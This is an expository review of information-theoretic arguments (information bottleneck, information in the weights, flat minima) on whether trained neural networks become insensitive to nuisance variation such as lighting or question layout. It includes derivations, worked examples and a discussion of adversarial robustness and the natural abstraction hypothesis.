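# Whether learned representations in large neural networks are robust to nuisance input variation

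## Representations, nuisances and the claim under test

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the numbers before it, and these activations are the network's representation of the input at that layer. Much of the variation in inputs is irrelevant to the task. For example, a change in lighting alters a photograph of a mug, but the photograph still shows a mug. Researchers call such variation a nuisance, and a good deal of deep learning theory concerns whether and why trained networks become insensitive to it.

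According to one argument from information theory, a network's representations must be insensitive to nuisances if its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) hold little information about the training data. Achille and Soatto (2017) made this claim in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, and Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) refined it in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*. If this is true, ordinary training would produce a kind of robustness without being designed to. Yet networks with excellent test scores still fail on inputs with trivial changes, so either some step of the argument does not hold for real networks, or its conclusion is weaker than it appears.

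For example, if a classifier has to name the object in a photograph, the right answer for a given mug is the same whether the picture was taken at noon or under a lamp. Likewise, if a user gives a language model a multiple-choice question, the right answer is the same whether each option is on its own line or the options are run together in a sentence.

### What counts as a nuisance, and what it means to ignore one

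Here x is the input, y the correct label, n the nuisance and z the representation. The mutual information I(a;b) is the number of bits of information that a gives about b. Suppose the object is a mug or a bowl with equal probability, the light is daylight or lamplight with equal probability, and the two are independent. A clear photograph shows both, so I(x;y) and I(x;n) are each 1 bit, while I(y;n) is zero. The light is therefore a nuisance under Achille and Soatto's definition, because it affects the input but carries no information about the label.

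The definition depends on the task, since light would matter to a network that had to guess the time of day. It also depends on the data. If the photographer shot every mug at noon and every bowl at night, the light would predict the label perfectly and would not be a nuisance within that collection. A network could learn to rely on the light and then fail on a mug photographed under a lamp. A difference between the training data and the data a network is later given is called distribution shift.

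A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input has about the label, so that I(z;y) = I(x;y). It is minimal if, among sufficient representations, it keeps the least information about the input. In the mug-and-bowl world, a perfect copy of the photograph is sufficient and holds 2 bits. A representation that records only the object is also sufficient, but it holds 1 bit and is minimal. Achille and colleagues point out that it is trivial to be sufficient, because any copy of the input is, and equally trivial to ignore nuisances, because a constant output does. Doing both is harder. A minimal representation need not be narrow, since a layer of four thousand numbers can carry a single bit.

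Invariance means that the representation z does not depend on the nuisance n, which can be read in two ways. The statistical reading is independence, I(z;n) = 0. The stricter reading is that, for every input, z stays the same whenever n changes. A representation can satisfy the first and fail the second. For example, the background might also vary, plain or patterned with equal probability, and z might record the object plus an extra bit that is 1 when exactly one of "lamplight" and "patterned background" holds. Then z carries no information about the light, but switching on the lamp in any scene flips the extra bit. The statistical reading rules out this z only if it requires independence from light and background jointly, because z carries 1 bit about the pair.

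Sensitivity is how far the representation or output moves when the input changes a little. The usual measure is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. If brightening every pixel by 1% lowers the score for "mug" from 0.90 to 0.88, the network is mildly sensitive to that change. Text changes in discrete steps, so for the two question layouts it is more natural to compare the answers directly. A representation can have low sensitivity to a nuisance and still contain information about it. For example, a representation equal to the label (0 or 1) plus 0.001 times the light (0 or 1) barely moves when the light changes, but anyone who reads it to three decimal places can tell which light was on.

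### Information in the weights, and flatness

Counting the digits stored on disk overstates how much the weights have learned from the training data, because most weights can change slightly without harming the predictions. If a weight is 0.7312 and rounding it to 0.7 doesn't change the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), then the last three digits hold no information the task needs.

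Achille and colleagues turn this into a definition. Before seeing the data, choose a distribution P over possible weights. After training, choose a distribution Q, which one can picture as a cloud of perturbed weights around the trained ones, so as to minimise

expected training loss under Q + β · KL(Q‖P).

The KL divergence in the second term is the number of nats (a unit like bits) needed to describe weights drawn from Q to someone who expected P. Its value at the minimum is the information in the weights. A higher β penalizes precision more, so the best cloud is wider and the loss somewhat larger. The amount of information depends on P and β, so it is useful for comparisons but not very meaningful as an absolute number.

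A network can fit randomly labelled images, but only by memorising them. Achille and Soatto found, with the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, that the information needed to do this grows in proportion to the number of images. With the true labels, the information needed levels off at a value that depends on the dataset but hardly on its size. "Low information" in this theory therefore means low compared with memorisation, rather than close to zero.

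Flatness is a related geometric idea. A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss rises slowly when the weights move away from it, and sharp if it rises fast. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) gives a common measure, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights), and the standard objection to it, due to Laurent Dinh and colleagues. In a network whose units pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the measured curvature but leaves every output the same. So flatness figures for two networks are comparable only if something fixes the scale of the weights. Achille and Soatto show that flat minima have low information, with a bound that includes the size of the weights, but they note that minima with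 low information need not be flat.

### Three things called compression

"Compressed" can describe a network in at least three senses, and the literature moves between them rather freely.

Compression can mean restricting activations, as when a narrow layer or noise injected between layers limits how much information about the input gets through. It can also refer to a flat minimum, where the network has not been made smaller but its weights could be described coarsely without much loss. Engineers usually mean using fewer or coarser weights. They prune a network by deleting weights, or quantise it by storing each weight in, say, 8 bits instead of 32.

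A network at a flat minimum should tolerate quantisation well, because rounding perturbs the weights. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) makes this argument for image generators, comparing their output at 32-bit and 8-bit precision. However, a network that has been compressed is not necessarily at a flat minimum. A pruned network may depend on the exact value of every remaining weight, which would make its minimum sharp. Nor does a small file imply that the activations have discarded information about the input, because a network with few weights can still pass its input along nearly intact. A finding that pruned networks are more robust, or less robust, is therefore only indirect evidence about a theory of flat minima.

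### Average case and worst case

"Robust" needs similar care. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate two quantities. Take a classifier f and a set of corruptions c, weighted by how often they occur in the world. Changes in brightness with the strength of daylight are one of their examples. Average-case robustness is the expected accuracy on corrupted inputs,

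E over c of P[f(c(x)) = y].

Worst-case robustness allows any small change δ up to a budget b and counts the most damaging one,

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P[f(x + δ) = y].

In practice, attackers choose a new δ for each image, so the minimum should be inside the probability. An adversarial example is an input that a deliberate search has altered slightly so that the network errs, although the correct answer is unchanged. For the language model, average-case robustness is accuracy over the layouts people type, and worst-case robustness depends on whether any permitted layout produces a wrong answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure whether the prediction stays the same under small changes, even if it is wrong, so a classifier that calls the mug a bowl in every light gets a perfect score on this measure.

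Average-case and worst-case robustness can differ greatly. If a network names the mug correctly in 999 of 1,000 equally likely lighting settings, its average-case robustness on that mug is 99.9%, but its worst-case robustness is zero.

Mutual information is an average-case measure. A representation that is identical in 999 of those settings and different in the last one carries only about 0.011 bits about the light. Inputs with zero probability don't affect the measure at all, but an adversary can still use them. A representation can therefore have a very small I(z;n) and still fail in ways that a determined search will find.

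### The claim as a chain

The full claim needs three links, and each could fail while the others hold.

The training link is the claim that ordinary training produces weights with little information about the training data. In practice, hardly anyone adds the penalty on information to the loss, so the theory relies on training to limit that information as a side effect. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates the slope of the loss from small batches of examples, and the resulting noise tends to push the weights out of sharp minima. Measurements of curvature or description length during normal training bear directly on this claim. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports one such test, which froze a network's early layers at different points in training and retrained the rest. Layers frozen early in training led to a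 flatter loss surface than layers frozen late, which led to a markedly steeper one, and retraining did not undo the difference. This is evidence against the view that training steadily flattens the solution, though curvature is an imperfect proxy for information.

The weights link is the claim that low-information weights produce activations with little information about the input beyond what the label requires. This is hard to state formally because a trained network is a deterministic function, so the mutual information between continuous inputs and activations is usually infinite. Achille and colleagues therefore count only the information that remains after adding as much noise to the weights as the training loss tolerates. They call this effective information and prove that it falls as the information in the weights falls. This weakens the claim considerably, because the activations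 may still contain details of the input that another program could recover, even if the classifier doesn't use them.

The best evidence that information in the weights affects the activations would come from experiments that change that information, hold accuracy and architecture fixed, and measure the activations. A correlation would be weak evidence, since the activations could instead be influencing the weights. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a post by an alignment researcher, argues for this reverse influence. When a network discards the information that distinguishes two training inputs, the two tend to impose overlapping constraints on the weights. More directions in weight space then leave every training output unchanged, which makes the minimum flatter.

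The activations link is the claim that activations with so little information do not depend on nuisances. This is close to a theorem if independence is meant in the statistical sense. Whether it extends to single inputs and worst-case changes is still open. The natural test is to vary only the nuisance, by relighting the mug or reformatting the question, and measure how much the representation and the answer change.

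An adversarial example proves that one network is sensitive to one change, but it does not show which step in the theory's argument failed, if any did. The network's weights may have held a lot of information, in which case the theory never applied to it. Or every step may have held on average, which guarantees nothing about a particular adversarial input. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the weights and activations of the same network that fails.

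### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, care about these questions largely because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* states it as three claims: what matters about a physical system from far away fits in a compact summary, these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and many different learners will converge on them. If the hypothesis is right, a capable network will have something close to the human concept of a mug, which engineers could locate and refer to. If networks' representations retain nuisance variation, their concepts may match ours only on familiar inputs.

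Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one learner's concept is guaranteed to be a function of another's. The concept must be recoverable from each part of the system separately, and the parts must be independent once it is known. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions for widely separated portions of the gas. The theorem assumes that both learners already make the same predictions, so it does not show that trained networks acquire such concepts. Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions*, had earlier objected that no theorem implied convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the reported similarity between different networks' representations came from the networks' size. After they corrected for this, the representations still had similar near neighbours for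 each input, but not similar distances between inputs. The post *convergent abstraction hypothesis* accepts that learners often converge but argues that the agreement may be fragile. Its main evidence is adversarial examples, in which a classifier that labels ordinary photographs of apples as people do labels one a toaster after a change that people barely notice.

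## Why a minimal representation ignores nuisances

The activations link rests on a short proof that applies to any representation, whatever produced it. The proof builds on the information bottleneck. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed a principled way to decide which parts of a signal matter, which is to name a second variable and keep only what helps to predict it. In a speech recording, if the second variable is the transcript, the words matter and the speaker's voice mostly doesn't, while the reverse is true if it is the speaker's identity.

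For a classifier, the second variable is the label. The method chooses, for each input x, a probability distribution over values of z so as to minimise

I(z;x) − β · I(z;y).

The first term charges for every bit kept about the input, the second rewards bits about the label, and β sets the exchange rate. At β = 0 the best choice is to map every input to the same point. Tishby and colleagues showed that the best distribution satisfies

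p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · exp(−β · KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z))).

This formula depends on the input x only through the label probabilities p(y|x). Two photographs with the same label probabilities therefore get the same distribution over z, however different they look.

Achille and Soatto write the objective as H(y|z) + β · I(z;x), where H(y|z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once z is known, and β now multiplies the compression term. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) point out in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that ordinary classifier training corresponds to β = 0, with no explicit reward for compression. If the input determines the label, keeping exactly the label is optimal for every β between 0 and 1, but at β = 0 a complete copy of the input is just as good. In principle, a small positive β would be enough to favor keeping only the label.

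### Deriving the bound

Proposition 3.1 of Achille and Soatto limits how much information a sufficient representation z can contain about a nuisance n. It assumes that n is independent of the task variable y and that both affect z only through the input x. The second condition holds for any network that receives only x.

Processing cannot create information, so z carries no more information about the pair (y, n) than about x:

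I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x).

The chain rule for mutual information splits the left side into what z reveals about the nuisance and what it reveals about the label to someone who already knows the nuisance:

I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n).

Because n is independent of y, knowing n alone leaves the uncertainty about y unchanged, so H(y|n) = H(y). Knowing n as well as z can only reduce the uncertainty, so H(y|z,n) ≤ H(y|z). Subtracting gives

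I(z;y|n) = H(y) − H(y|z,n) ≥ H(y) − H(y|z) = I(z;y).

Together these lines give I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(z;y), which holds whether or not z is sufficient. Sufficiency means I(z;y) = I(x;y), and so

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The right side is the information z keeps about the input beyond what the input reveals about the label. The information z keeps about any nuisance cannot exceed this amount.

The surplus is also almost entirely nuisance information. To see why, imagine laying out all possible photographs of mugs in one line and all photographs of bowls in another, and let n be a photograph's relative position in its line, from 0 to 1. This n is independent of the label, and label and position together identify the photograph. For this nuisance the first inequality becomes an equality, and

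I(z;n) = I(z;x) − I(x;y) − ε, with ε = I(z;y|n) − I(x;y).

The remainder ε lies between 0 and H(y|x), the uncertainty about the label after seeing the input, because I(z;y|n) cannot exceed H(y). If the input always determines the label, ε is zero, and a sufficient representation is independent of every nuisance if and only if it is minimal.

Noisy labels weaken this guarantee. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) analyses a source in which one bit determines the label except for random errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sufficient representation must still keep the whole bit, but that bit carries only 0.53 bits of information about the recorded label. The bound cannot fall below 0.47 bits, so minimality no longer guarantees independence from nuisances.

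### A label and three nuisance bits

Suppose the object is a mug or a bowl with equal probability, and the light has eight equally likely settings, independent of the object. A clear photograph shows both, so it holds 4 bits of information, 1 about the object, which is the label, and 3 about the light.

| What z keeps | I(z;x) | Bound on I(z;n) | Actual I(z;n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input | 4 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
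| The label and one bit about the light | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The label only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

All three representations are sufficient, so a classifier could use any of them and be perfectly accurate, and its accuracy wouldn't reveal which one the network has learned. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) raises the same problem for neural circuits: a "copycat" network that only passes its input along can perform as well as one that has computed the answer, so circuits need to be tested for minimality as well as sufficiency.

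The bound covers all nuisances at once, so it can be loose for a particular one. If the extra bit in the middle row records whether the light is warm or cool, z carries 1 bit about colour and nothing about the lamp's position.

Armstrong proves that the waste in such representations can always be removed. Any z can be replaced with a version that averages over the irrelevant part of the input. The new version keeps as much information about the label, and its total information is lower by exactly the amount z contained about the irrelevant part. In this example, each copied bit about the light adds one bit to the total information but nothing about the object.

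### Bottlenecks and depth

Achille and Soatto draw two corollaries for networks with several layers. In the first, layer z₂ receives its input from layer z₁ through a channel with limited capacity. A pooling layer, which merges neighbouring activations, can have this effect, and so can dropout, which switches units off at random during training. If z₂ is still sufficient, then

I(z₂;n) ≤ I(z₁;z₂) − I(x;y).

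In the mug-and-bowl example, a 2-bit channel that preserves the label has at most 1 bit left for the light. Without the sufficiency condition, the channel could pass 2 bits about the light and lose the object, so training has to ensure that the label gets through.

The second corollary is that the last layer is at least as insensitive to nuisances as every earlier layer, in the statistical sense. This holds if each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, because information about a nuisance then cannot increase from one layer to the next. The last layer need not be more insensitive, since a layer that transforms its input reversibly discards no information. Achille and Soatto add that very deep networks are harder to train, so the last layer may fail to be sufficient. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer, so the corollary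 applies to whole blocks of these networks rather than to single layers.

These bounds are useful only when I(z;x) is finite, but it is usually infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved this for several common activation functions and almost every choice of weights. Achille and Soatto avoid the problem by treating representations as noisy.

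### One pattern in a million

Even a bound of zero or nearly zero limits only statistical dependence. Suppose twenty lamps light the scene, each on or off with equal probability, independently of the object. There are 2²⁰ patterns, so each has a probability of about one in a million. Let z equal the label, except on one pattern, where it equals the opposite label.

Mugs and bowls are equally common, so z is "mug" half the time under every pattern, including the one that flips it. I(z;n) is therefore exactly zero, even for all twenty lamps jointly. Requiring joint independence ruled out the earlier example with lamplight and a patterned background, but it doesn't rule out this one, because the label is random and z has the same distribution with or without the flip. The lost label information is the entropy of a one-in-a-million event, about 0.00002 bits. Yet anyone who sets the lamps to that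 pattern makes z wrong for every mug and bowl. A test set of 10,000 photographs would have about a 1% chance of containing the pattern.

Measuring dependence separately for each label detects the flip. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a conditional version of the bound, which for a single label is I(z;n|y) ≤ I(z;x|y). Among mugs alone, z changes only on the bad pattern, so I(z;n|y) is about 0.00002 bits, which is no longer zero but is too small to notice in practice.

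The example illustrates a general gap between independence and strict, input-by-input invariance. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a predictor as counterfactually invariant if changing only the irrelevant variable would leave its output the same. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independence conditions limits how often a two-valued output changes when the variable changes. In the paper's simplest case, a fair coin decides whether the output copies the variable or reverses it. The output is then independent of the variable, but changing the variable always changes the output. Independence can still be a useful training target, and Veitch and colleagues report that penalising dependence worked well in their text classification experiments.

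Exact sufficiency excludes the flip. If z is occasionally "mug" for a bowl, it lacks some label information and is not sufficient. Exact sufficiency and exact minimality together give a stronger result than independence. When the input determines the label, they imply I(z;x|y) = 0, so all inputs of positive probability with the same label produce the same distribution over z, which is strict invariance.

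Real networks are at best nearly sufficient, and nobody could measure a shortfall of 0.00002 bits on a realistic test set. Near-sufficiency limits how common failures can be, because each kind of failure loses label information roughly in proportion to its frequency. But an adversary needs to find only one failure, and near-sufficiency doesn't limit how bad a rare one can be.

### Inputs outside the distribution

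Even the exact version does not cover inputs with zero probability. Amjad and Geiger construct two networks for a problem in which all inputs fall in four separate regions, two for each class. Both networks compute the same outputs throughout these regions, so every information quantity is identical, and both classify perfectly. In the gaps between the regions, however, only one network's output has sharp transitions. A little noise can push an input into a gap, where that network is more likely to err. Minimising the bottleneck objective does not favour the better network.

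Adversarial changes to photographs may well produce inputs of this kind, since no camera would have recorded them. The theorem gives little reason to expect adversarial robustness even from networks trained on a bottleneck objective. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) concluded in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* that earlier work had overestimated how robust these networks are.

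### Irrelevant variables that predict the label

The derivation also requires the nuisance to be independent of the label. A background that correlates with the class is therefore not a nuisance in this sense, even if a person would consider it irrelevant. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses the word differently, applying it to variables that correlate with the label, which the theorem does not cover.

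Such correlations arise easily. Veitch and colleagues use online reviews to describe two ways this happens. The first is a common cause. If book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers also mark more reviews as helpful, then a positive tone predicts helpfulness. The second is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then genre predicts the rating.

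Compression doesn't remove these dependences. In the collection where the photographer shot every mug at noon and every bowl at night, a representation that records only the light is sufficient and minimal, and so is one that records only the object. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either. When the correlation is partial and some photographs are too blurred to show which object they contain, the light adds information about the label, so a sufficient representation has to keep it. Researchers call a network's reliance on such a cue a shortcut.

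Achille and Soatto reject a looser definition, in which a nuisance is any variable n that adds no information about the label y once the input x is known, so that I(y;n|x) = 0. They consider it too weak because, if the input determines the label, every variable meets the condition, including the label itself.

### One task at a time

Minimality is relative to a task, so changing the task can turn a nuisance into a signal. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, note that orientation is often irrelevant in natural photographs but can matter for diagnosis in medical images. They argue that a network trained on one narrow kind of image will discard the information it would need to recognise images of other kinds. If every training picture is an X-ray, knowing that a picture is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another. In one test, a detector built on a network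 trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits as familiar, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the medical images. This result fits the theory but is indirect evidence, because a detector can fail to use information that the representation still contains.

A representation meant for several tasks has to keep the information that each task requires. A network that must name the object and also estimate the time of day has to keep information about the light, so the part that names the object will receive activations that depend on the light. Armstrong stresses that sufficiency has to be checked separately for each task. Achille and Soatto leave the reuse of a representation for a different task to future work.

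For general-purpose models, it is therefore unclear what qualifies as a nuisance under the theorem. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) defines a nuisance, for models that match images with text, as whatever appears in only one of the two. By this definition, lighting is a nuisance if captions never reflect it, but not if some captions mention a sunset. The problem is harder for language models that learn by predicting the next piece of text. The layout of a multiple-choice question is irrelevant to the right answer, but it helps predict the layout of the text that follows. Even a minimal representation must therefore keep this information if it is to be sufficient for next-word prediction.

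## How information in the weights limits sensitivity to the input

A representation that keeps little beyond the label carries little information about any nuisance, whatever network produced it. The link between information in the weights and sensitivity to the input is supposed to explain why a trained network would have such a representation. The idea is that imprecise weights produce imprecise activations, which cannot carry fine detail about the input.

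Researchers have formalized this idea in three ways. The first adds random noise to the weights and bounds the information that reaches the activations. The second adds no noise but counts only the information that would survive it. The third bounds the input gradient by the sharpness of the minimum, without measuring information.

### Noise on the weights

Achille and Soatto treat each trained weight as a random quantity ε·ŵ, where ŵ is the learned value and ε is noise with mean 1 and variance e^α − 1. At α = 0.01 the noise is about 10% of the weight's size, and at α = 1 it is about 131%. If every weight in a matrix W has the same noise level, then

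information in W = −½ · dim(W) · log α + constant,

where dim(W) is the number of weights. With the constant set to zero, α = exp(−2 · information / dim(W)). (The paper omits the 2 when it states this relation, which doesn't affect the argument.) The noise level that a weight tolerates at a minimum is proportional to β/(ŵ²H), where H is the curvature of the loss in that weight's direction. Flat minima therefore allow a larger α.

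Consider one unit of a layer, which computes z = Σ εᵢŵᵢxᵢ. Suppose the components of the input are uncorrelated and average zero. As the input varies, the noise-free sum Σ ŵᵢxᵢ has some variance S, and the noise on the weights adds a variance of about (e^α − 1)·S. If both are roughly Gaussian, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives the information that z carries about x:

½ log(1 + S / ((e^α − 1)·S)) = −½ log(1 − e^(−α)).

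Achille and Soatto call this function g(α). It falls from 2.3 nats at α = 0.01 to 0.23 nats at α = 1. For a whole linear layer, they show that

g(α) ≤ [I(z;x) + TC(z)] / dim(z) ≤ g(α) + c,

where dim(z) is the number of units and c is a correction of at most 1 that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The total correlation TC(z) measures how much the units depend on one another. The sum I(z;x) + TC(z) is what each unit reveals about the input by itself, added up over the units. If two units reveal the same thing, the sum counts it twice, and TC(z) is the excess.

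So for a single layer, lowering the information in the weights must lower this sum. It need not lower I(z;x) by the same amount, because the units may become less redundant instead.

With several layers, information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next, so the tightest layer limits everything after it. Corollary 5.3 of the paper states this as

I(z_L;x) ≤ min over layers k of dim(z_k) · [g(α_k) + 1],

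with the correction c rounded up to 1. (The proof uses the number of outputs of each noisy layer as the width.) Achille and Soatto note that this version need not be tight. Noise in a layer limits what can pass through it, but the limit may be far above the amount of information about the input that actually does.

### The bound for a layer of 4,096 units

A layer of 4,096 units is an ordinary size for a large network. The table shows the most information such a layer can carry about the input under the corollary at several noise levels, both with the correction c and with c set to zero.

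| α | Noise relative to the weight | Bound as stated | Bound with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 13,500 nats | 9,400 nats |
| 0.1 | 32% | 8,900 nats | 4,800 nats |
| 1 | 131% | 5,000 nats | 940 nats |
| 3 | 437% | 4,200 nats | 105 nats |

A label with 1,000 classes holds at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information. At α = 1, where the noise is larger than the weights, the layer may still carry about 5,000 nats (900 bytes), and nearly all of that could be information about nuisances.

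As stated, the bound never falls below one nat per unit, however noisy the weights are. A 1,000-class label holds 6.9 nats, so the bound could show that a representation is minimal for that task only if some layer had six units or fewer. It could never show this for the choice between a mug and a bowl, where the label holds 0.69 nats. The one-nat minimum comes mostly from rounding c up, but even without the rounding, the noise would have to be about 17 times the size of the weights to bring the limit for 4,096 units down to 6.9 nats.

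An upper bound this loose cannot show whether a layer is invariant, because it is compatible both with a layer that keeps only the label and with one that keeps thousands of nats about the lighting. In theory, reducing the information in the weights lowers the bound, but experiments are needed to show whether the information in real activations falls too.

### Occluded digits

Achille and Soatto tested this prediction on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They covered each digit with ten 4×4 squares at random positions, so the nuisance n was the pattern of squares. They trained classifiers with different penalties β on the information in the weights and used the last convolutional layer before classification as the representation z.

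I(z;n) was estimated with a second network, a discriminator, trained to judge whether a representation z came from an image with a given pattern n or from an image with a random one. The ratio p(z|n)/p(z) can be computed from an ideal discriminator's output, and the average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information.

The estimated information about the nuisance in the representation, I(z;n), fell as the information in the weights fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. This controlled evidence supports the link between information in the weights and sensitivity to nuisance variation.

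This result supports the general mechanism more than the bound. The representation has 9,408 numbers, so the corollary as stated would allow more than 9,000 nats. The positions of ten squares contain only about 49 nats in total, so something other than this limit must have made I(z;n) fall.

Achille and Soatto also give no guarantee of the estimate's quality. A discriminator too weak to find the pattern would produce a low estimate even if z contained a lot of information. The noise that lowers the information in the weights also blurs the activations directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a network trained and run without noise would discard the squares.

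In a second demonstration, Achille and Soatto trained classifiers to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of faces, then trained a generator to reconstruct each face from its representation. With less information in the weights, the reconstructions kept the hair colour, sex and expression but had different backgrounds and hairstyles. These results are example pictures rather than measurements.

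### Information that the classifier uses

Networks normally run without noise on their weights, and their activations then contain far more information than the label. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that one can often reconstruct an image from a classifier's last layer. They therefore use effective information, the part that survives a tolerable amount of noise on the weights.

The definition uses the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much the predicted label probabilities change when the weights change. For a small change δ in the weights, the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions is proportional to δᵀFδ. When the network predicts almost all training examples correctly, F is close to the Hessian of the loss, so low Fisher information corresponds to a flat minimum.

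Achille and colleagues imagine adding Gaussian noise with covariance βF⁻¹ to the trained weights. This noise is large in directions that barely affect the predictions and small in directions that affect them strongly. The effective information is

I_eff(x;z) = I(x;z′),

where z′ is the activations that the noisy weights would produce. In the earlier example of a representation equal to the label plus 0.001 times the light, z carries 1 bit about the light when there is no noise. If the imagined noise moves z by about 0.05, the effective information about the light is only about 0.00007 bits.

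The proof that effective information falls with F has two steps. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, small noise makes z′ roughly Gaussian with covariance βJF⁻¹Jᵀ. A change in the input shifts the centre of this distribution, and the shift is detectable only if it is large compared with the noise. The Fisher information that z′ carries about the input expresses this comparison:

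F_z|x = (1/β) · (∂z/∂x)ᵀ (J F⁻¹ Jᵀ)⁻¹ (∂z/∂x).

Scaling F down increases the noise and makes every input change harder to detect. (The paper has JFJᵀ in place of the inverse, which is not equal in general, but the conclusion holds for both.)

The second step, which converts this quantity into mutual information, is much weaker. It uses an approximation that is valid when each z′ corresponds to a nearly unique input. But a representation that ignores lighting is compatible with many photographs of the same mug, so the approximation is least reliable for the representations the theory is meant to find. The formula also contains the logarithm of the determinant of F_z|x, so it gives minus infinity if the layer has fewer units than the input has pixels, because the determinant is then zero.

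Even if the approximation held, information about the nuisance could remain in the exact activations, as Achille and colleagues note. An adversary also attacks a network that is running with its exact weights, a case the definition does not cover.

The experiments measured Fisher information in the weights of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. It was much lower after training with small batches on CIFAR-10, and also after training on fewer classes. The experiments did not measure the activations, so they do not test whether the activations lose nuisance information as a result.

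### From weight gradients to input gradients

The third derivation requires no noise or prior. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start with the first layer, which multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁. Suppose we brighten a photograph x by adding δ to its pixels. This changes the result of the multiplication by W₁δ. Adding W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁ instead would have the same effect. So if small changes to the weights barely change the network's output, small changes to this photograph must also barely change it.

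To make this precise, let f be the network's output, taken to be a single number, and let h = W₁x. Write u for the gradient of f with respect to h. The chain rule gives

∇_W₁ f = u xᵀ and ∇ₓ f = W₁ᵀ u.

The norm of u xᵀ is exactly ‖u‖·‖x‖. The norm of W₁ᵀu is at most ‖W₁‖·‖u‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖u‖ gives

‖∇ₓ f‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖.

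For example, if ‖W₁‖ is 2, ‖x‖ is 50 and the weight gradient is 5, the input gradient is at most 0.2.

The next step connects the weight gradient to sharpness. For the squared-error loss (1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over n training examples, differentiating twice with respect to all the weights W gives the Hessian

H = (1/n) Σ [∇_W f ∇_W fᵀ + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²_W f].

If the network fits every training example exactly, the second term vanishes. The trace of H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is then the average squared weight gradient:

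Tr(H) = (1/n) Σ ‖∇_W f(xᵢ)‖².

The first layer's weights are only some of the weights, so their gradient cannot be larger than the full gradient. Squaring the earlier inequality and averaging over the training examples gives

(1/n) Σ ‖∇ₓ f(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) · Tr(H).

A flat minimum, meaning one with a small trace, therefore limits the average sensitivity at the training inputs. The limit applies to all small input changes, whether or not they are nuisances. It doesn't cover large changes, such as replacing daylight with lamplight, because the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of each input. *Generalization in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (Borovykh, Oosterlee and Bohté, 2019) had earlier related the width of a minimum to resistance to input noise.

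Ma and Ying extend the result to a small region around each training input, provided that the weight gradient doesn't grow abruptly near the trained weights. They also show that stochastic gradient descent can settle stably at a minimum only if the average squared gradient for each weight is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

This guarantee also weakens with scale. Summed over 10 million weights at a learning rate of 0.1, it allows a trace of up to 200 million. With the norms from the example above, the typical input gradient could be as high as 566. Versions of the result that use higher moments of the gradient depend less on the number of weights. However, their bound on how far the output moves near a training input includes the square root of the input dimension, which is about 388 for a colour image of 224×224 pixels.

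### Conditions on the three results

| Derivation | What it limits | Conditions on weights and inputs | Conditions on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achille and Soatto | Information in noisy activations | Improper prior, uncorrelated inputs, roughly Gaussian activations | Noise on the weights |
| Achille and colleagues | Effective information | Improper prior, small noise, activations that nearly identify the input | Few training errors, so that F approximates the Hessian |
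| Ma and Ying | Average squared input gradient at training inputs | Moderate first-layer norm, inputs not close to zero | Squared error, near-zero training loss |

Achille and Soatto use a prior proportional to 1/|w|, which suits weights of any scale. This prior is improper, meaning its probabilities do not add up to a finite total, so the information in the weights is defined only up to an arbitrary constant.

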